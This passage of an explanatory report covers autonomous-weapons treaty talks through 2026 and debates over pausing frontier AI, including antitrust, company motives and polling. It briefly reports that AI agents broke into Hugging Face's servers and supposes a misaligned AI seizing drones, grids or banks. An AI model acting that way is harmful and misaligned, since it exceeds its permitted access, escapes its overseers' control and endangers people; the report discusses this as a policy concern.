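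More than 8,000 people signed, including many who now disagree about a pause. Yudkowsky, Soares and Grace signed, as did LeCun, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the three founders of DeepMind. They could agree in 2015 because none of them had to give anything up for more safety research. Elon Musk, another signatory, gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

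In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed autonomous weapons among the topics researchers might study. They asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, and whether governments could enforce one.

Russell and Tegmark backed a second letter without waiting for the answers. Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It did not count cruise missiles, or drones whose targets people choose, as autonomous. The word "offensive" also leaves room for defensive systems, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

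Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, including 14 current or former presidents of the field's professional organisations. Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* names the physicist Stephen Hawking, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as signatories. Stop Killer Robots reports that more than 3,000 researchers had signed by January 2016.

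The signatories argued mainly that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow. Because these weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists, dictators and warlords would soon be able to buy them.

"Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers" (2015) also argues that a ban would protect AI research. It says that most AI researchers have no wish to build weapons, and that if a few did, the public might turn against the whole field and lose its benefits. It compares AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

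Chemistry is a good precedent for the legal part of this argument. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A factory may make large amounts of a poisonous substance for plastics or pesticides, but not for use as a weapon. Chemical research and industry have continued under the treaty.

The signatories overstated the success of such agreements when they wrote that they had "successfully prohibited" these weapons. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for well over a decade after signing the treaty against them. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to enforce because, as the signatories noted, they need no hard-to-obtain raw materials, so inspectors would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to look for.

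### Why the institute later asked for a pause

The 2015 plan relied on safety research to deal with every danger other than weapons, so it could work only if that research kept up with AI capabilities. By 2023 the institute thought the research had fallen behind. Its letter that March said nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed, and asked for the six-month halt.

In 2015 most AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces or playing a game, so it made sense to ask which jobs to forbid. By contrast, GPT-4 was a general model that could do many different jobs. A developer could lose control of such a model while still testing it, before anyone had decided what to use it for, so a ban on particular uses would come too late to prevent this.

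The institute kept to its earlier plan. Tegmark was still campaigning for a weapons treaty in November 2026, and the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, like the weapons letter, would prohibit one thing and allow most AI work to continue. But the statement would prohibit a level of capability, which companies can reach only through research, so research toward it would also have to stop at some point.

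### What governments are negotiating

Most governments that want a treaty support a version of the "two-tier" approach, which would ban the worst autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a version that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. Others, such as systems that attack tanks or missiles, would remain legal, with limits on their targets, duration, area of operation, and use near civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

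Many states would ban only autonomous weapons that no army could use in line with the laws of war. Using those weapons is already illegal, so such a ban would mainly clarify existing law. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go much further.

The UN General Assembly has repeatedly voted by large majorities for action on autonomous weapons. Its first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. A second passed by 166 to 3 a year later (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024)), and a third by 164 to 6 in December 2025 (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). The 2025 text urged the expert talks in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In an October 2026 committee vote, 163 states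 supported the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These resolutions are not binding, and the states that matter most to a ban have been the least enthusiastic. Russia voted against them in both 2023 and 2024, while China, Israel and Iran abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The abstainers in 2024 also included Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, all of which have reason to fear a Russian attack (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States is not listed as opposing or abstaining in either year, but by autumn 2026 it had become one of the main opponents.

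The expert talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. On 5 September 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of turning the talks into treaty negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

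The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to start negotiations on a binding agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

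Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the members met informally all week and never formally adopted an agenda. After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who explains that the agreed text left out the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions".

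The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Tegmark complained that states had found it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The members now have a deadline, but they have not decided whether the result will be legally binding, and Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028.

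Supporters could also write a treaty elsewhere, as other groups of countries did for land mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Rauf thinks this depends on how the next two years go. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. The ban on land mines still made them much rarer, partly because using them became embarrassing. But in 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

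### What the United States and China have said

Governments have also made looser promises about military AI. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not define what level was appropriate. More than 50 countries, led by the United States, endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI introduced that year. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

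Bessent reported an unwritten and apparently broader understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

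The narrow version would permit most of what campaigners want to ban, while the broad one might forbid it, depending on what "involved" means. Under the narrow version, a general could send a thousand drones that choose their own targets, because a human would have launched the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is at most a sign that both leaders think some military decisions are too important to leave to AI.

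### The case for autonomous weapons

Militaries want autonomous weapons mainly because they can react faster than people and keep working when radio links fail. A missile can reach a ship too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot, so navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades. In Ukraine, both sides jam the signals that pilots use to control drones. A drone that can recognise its target and finish the attack alone is still useful if it loses its link. The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, quoted by Deen, calls drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation.

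People pilot most drones, so drone use does not yet show how well autonomous weapons work. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, but ABC News reports that no army has deployed them widely. Campaigners who want a ban before armies depend on these weapons probably have little time left.

The humanitarian argument is that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers. Replying in the magazine IEEE Spectrum to the 2015 letter, the journalist Evan Ackerman argued that nobody could stop people from building such cheap technology, so it would be better to make armed robots behave ethically. A robot can wait to see whether someone is a threat, because nobody dies if it waits too long. At the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government argued that better automatic targeting could make weapons more accurate, and that munitions that disarm themselves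 would leave fewer explosives behind for civilians to find.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that trained soldiers from democracies break the laws of war so often that robots would do better. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh pointed out that anyone who believes this should hardly expect dictators and terrorists to program their own robots to follow those laws. Soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot protesters, whereas a few people who control an army of robots can be sure it will obey.

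Both sides could be right about different weapons. A system that shoots only at missiles or tanks offers most of the military advantages with much less danger to civilians, and the Red Cross's proposed rules would allow it. Defenders of weapons that target people would need much better evidence that software can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer with a tool, or recognise someone trying to surrender.

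### Is a use easier to restrict than research?

Supporters of banning particular uses of AI can point out that everyone knows roughly what an autonomous weapon is, but nobody has found a way to tell when a model is about to become superintelligent. The text of September 2026 supports this argument, because governments that agree on little else accepted its definition of autonomous weapons.

A country can still avoid a ban by defining the banned weapons narrowly. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its description of an unacceptable weapon included features such as being impossible to switch off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would have given up little.

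Human involvement is just as hard to define. Suppose software picks out 200 targets an hour and an officer approves each one. Working without a break, the officer has 18 seconds per target. A human has made every decision, as a treaty might require, but has had almost no time to disagree with the software.

General-purpose AI makes a ban on autonomous weapons harder to maintain. A model that recognises people and vehicles in video could guide a delivery robot, find survivors after an earthquake or choose targets for a drone. Under a ban on uses, a company could develop that model freely and break the law only by connecting it to a weapon. Researchers wanted this in 2015 because their own work would stay legal. But an army could also complete nearly every step legally and take the last one when a war began. Anyone can download some models, so the developer might never know that an army had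 used its model.

The biggest problem with banning autonomous weapons is inspection, because a drone that waits for a pilot's command can be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and did, and the military would deposit a code that would reveal any later change to the record. If someone alleged that a weapon had acted alone, the military could open that record to show that a person had given the order. The method would protect military secrets most of the time, but it relies on governments opening records that might show they broke the ban.

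A ban on autonomous weapons would be easier to define than a pause on frontier AI research, but probably harder to check. Inspectors can look for a forbidden training run by searching for a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but to find forbidden weapons they would have to examine the software in millions of cheap drones owned by armies that do not want to be inspected.

Supporters also hope that a weapons treaty would teach rival governments to cooperate on AI. Diplomats would get to know one another, inspectors would gain experience, and each side would learn whether the other kept its promises. But the talks have given Russia practice at blocking agreements, and the quarrel over the European Union's right to speak had nothing to do with AI. The talks may also finish too late to help with a pause, since the members have until 2028 to produce a text and Kokotajlo expects AI to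 match the best human AI researchers before then.

### Loss of control without weapons

The Hugging Face attack involved no weapons. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected any step of it or changed how OpenAI trained or tested its models.

A ban on autonomous weapons could reduce the damage a misaligned AI system might do, because fewer weapons could fire without a person's approval. It might also prevent accidental battles between automated forces that react faster than their commanders can follow. But an AI system that can break into well-defended servers might also take over remotely piloted drones, which the ban would allow. It could also harm people without military weapons, through power grids, banks or biology.

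Reducing the danger of losing control would therefore depend on safety research, the other part of the 2015 plan. Someone who expects that research to succeed at the present pace would find a weapons ban with no pause attractive, since it would not delay new medicines or stop companies from improving their models. Someone who agrees with Lifland that safety needs many years of slowdown would also have good reasons to support the ban, but could not accept it in place of a pause.

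## Who would decide on a pause, and who would gain from it?

Pausing or slowing frontier AI research would restrict AI companies, unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, which mainly restricts armies. Several AI company leaders still asked for a slower pace in September 2026, and many people suspected that the leaders expected to gain from it.

### Do the leading companies want protection?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. The government would make rivals adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf adds that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

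Karpf's most concrete criticism is about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and the government can impose huge fines. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as their Anthropic colleagues would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they were paid the same, the money would come from funders with a stake in it. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The law that Amodei proposed in November would give evaluators government backing, but somebody would still have to pay them.

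Critics on the right made a similar charge. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel" (quoted in *Hey Dario*, Washington Free Beacon, 2026). He thought they already had good business reasons to slow down, since customers want predictable models and a serious cyberattack could bring ruinous lawsuits. If so, each company could slow down alone. His argument may hold for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing when outsiders suffer the harm, as Hugging Face did, or when the damage exceeds what a company could pay.

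Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The company announced its six-week training delay 11 days later. Investors had some warning, because Amodei had called for a slower pace in September and about 100 of the prospectus's 335 pages dealt with risks (*MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative*, Newsroom America, 2026). But companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares, so those pages are weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

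Who would gain from a pause doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws that require them, and the alarms still save lives. MIRI was warning about superintelligence long before there was an industry to protect. Opponents of a slowdown, including Nvidia, which sells the chips, have interests too.

A company's motives matter more when the public has to take its word for something, as with Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up research. They matter less for the Hugging Face attack, because outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

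### Which pauses favour the companies already ahead?

The 2023 letter would probably have helped the companies that were behind. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis pointed out that a limit set at GPT-4's level would mainly stop OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the month the letter was published. His foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about $4 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

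Other designs would help different companies:

| Design | Who gains | How to reduce the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at the level of the best model | Companies just behind the leader | Keep the pause short, or set the limit lower |
| Limit far below the best models | Owners of existing models, since no newcomer can train a rival | Make owners license their models to others |
| Audits and safety cases for every developer | Large companies, which can easily afford them | Exempt small developers, or pay their costs |
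| Ban on publishing the weights of strong models | Companies that sell access to models they keep | Ban only models that fail a danger test |
| Private agreement among the leaders | The members, if they decide who else may join | Open membership and government supervision |

Who gains from a cap on capability research depends on the details. Suppose a large company has a million chips and a start-up has 20,000. If both may use only 15% for capability research, the large company can use 150,000 and the start-up 3,000, so the ratio is still 50 to 1. If the rule exempts the start-up, the ratio falls to 7.5 to 1. But large developers could then move forbidden research to friendly start-ups, which is the weakness Lifland and his colleagues found in the California bill.

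Once the developer of an open model has published its weights, it cannot withdraw the model or monitor the model's users, so it could not obey a rule that required either. Such a rule might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would still remove competitors that offer their models free.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The first well-known critics of the 2023 letter were the four researchers whose paper on language models it had cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They also thought it distracted people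 from present harms, including stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands.

They also objected to who was being consulted. They did not want the decision left to technology executives or to academics dependent on Silicon Valley money. They wanted to include people AI already affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering violent material. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

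The critics were right that a pause is a poor remedy for these harms, because it would leave existing products in use. Their claim about distraction is weaker, at least for the general public. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI as a threat to humanity's survival did not make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They did not measure how lawmakers divide their limited time.

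The two kinds of harm have also become harder to separate. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm was real and present, and a company was responsible for it. The break-in was also the kind of behaviour that people worried about loss of control had predicted.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. If rival AI companies agreed to delay better models, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output.

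Good intentions are not a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. A pause agreed between AI companies would delay a danger rather than a safety improvement, but it would also be an agreement among rivals not to compete on innovation.

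Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of prosecution can discourage even harmless cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. An analysis cited by the International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may limit such testing of unreleased models, which matter most for a pause.

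Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies six days after Amodei published his essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him the day it came out. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

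The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is not a promise to follow it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)), but that work need not include a slowdown.

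Few people in Washington wanted to grant AI companies an antitrust waiver. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for them in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But by September, Senator Josh Hawley was saying there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

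Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome government guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition, and suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The answers are anonymous and come from a panel chosen by a business lobby, so they are only a rough guide to professional opinion. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies can already do more together than the debate over a waiver implies.

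Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown. If Congress ordered every company to slow down, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank, 2026, in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

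The signatories included Soares, Aguirre, Miotti and the leaders of PauseAI, who all want AI development to stop or slow down. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. The statement is good evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic, but it contains no call for a pause, so it is not evidence of support for one. Some signatories, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, run AI companies with their own commercial interests.

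Anthropic had responded to most of these charges before the statement appeared. The signatories were right that the company had weakened its pledges, but their word "quietly" does not fit the pause policy, since Kaplan had defended the weaker version in Time in February.

The charge about lobbying followed the leak of a draft federal bill in October. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language because lawmakers wanted to see them in that form. He said it left out some of Amodei's ideas on pacing because they were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and he thought the terms were bad.

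When a campaigner for AI regulation asked that month why anyone should trust Anthropic, Amodei answered with his "race to the top" strategy. This answer will not satisfy people like Mowshowitz who think the strategy does more harm than good.

### What do the public and AI researchers want?

Most people want AI companies to be more careful, but support for a ban depends on the question asked. The table compares a British poll by YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI with three American polls, from NBC News, the Future of Life Institute, and Gallup. Gallup conducted its poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition.

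| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A law making developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% in favour |
| The same poll | The same people | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it fast with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
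| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never. 5%: keep the status quo |
| NBC News, March 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% yes, 34% no |

In the British poll, support fell by 27 percentage points when the question changed from a safety requirement to a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never allow it, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition. Gallup does not, and it found overwhelming support for rules even though its question mentioned slower development.

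Polls on the 2023 letter show a similar effect. YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities used wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

These questions leave out the hardest trade-offs. Someone who wants proof of safety may change their mind if China would not pause too, or if the delay would postpone a cancer treatment. About four-fifths of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them must therefore want both caution and an American lead, and a pause might force them to choose between the two.

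AI researchers are more divided than the public. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. They answered before the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

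### Who has the right to decide?

Companies can act fastest and know most about their own models. But they have a stake in the decision, they cannot bind their rivals, and an agreement between them might be illegal. Also, only 9% of respondents in the YouGov poll trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. This lack of trust is equally a problem for the present arrangement, in which the same executives decide to continue and nobody else has a vote.

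Legislatures have a better claim, because voters can remove lawmakers who choose badly and a law can bind every company in the country. But they act slowly. On 3 September the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Two weeks later, subscribers sued over this kind of agreement, and the lawmakers' statement gives companies no protection from federal antitrust law.

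A national legislature also represents only its own citizens, although a catastrophe could kill people everywhere. An international body could represent more of those at risk, but such bodies represent governments, and many governments are not elected. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let the United States and China each block a decision, though only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. They would have this power for a practical reason, since no pause could work without them, but this arrangement would leave most of humanity with little say over either the danger or the delay.

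The longer and wider a pause is, the more consent it needs. A company can stop its own training for a month without asking anyone. A worldwide prohibition lasting decades would also bind people too young to vote on it, which is another reason for the renewal clauses Carlsmith suggests.
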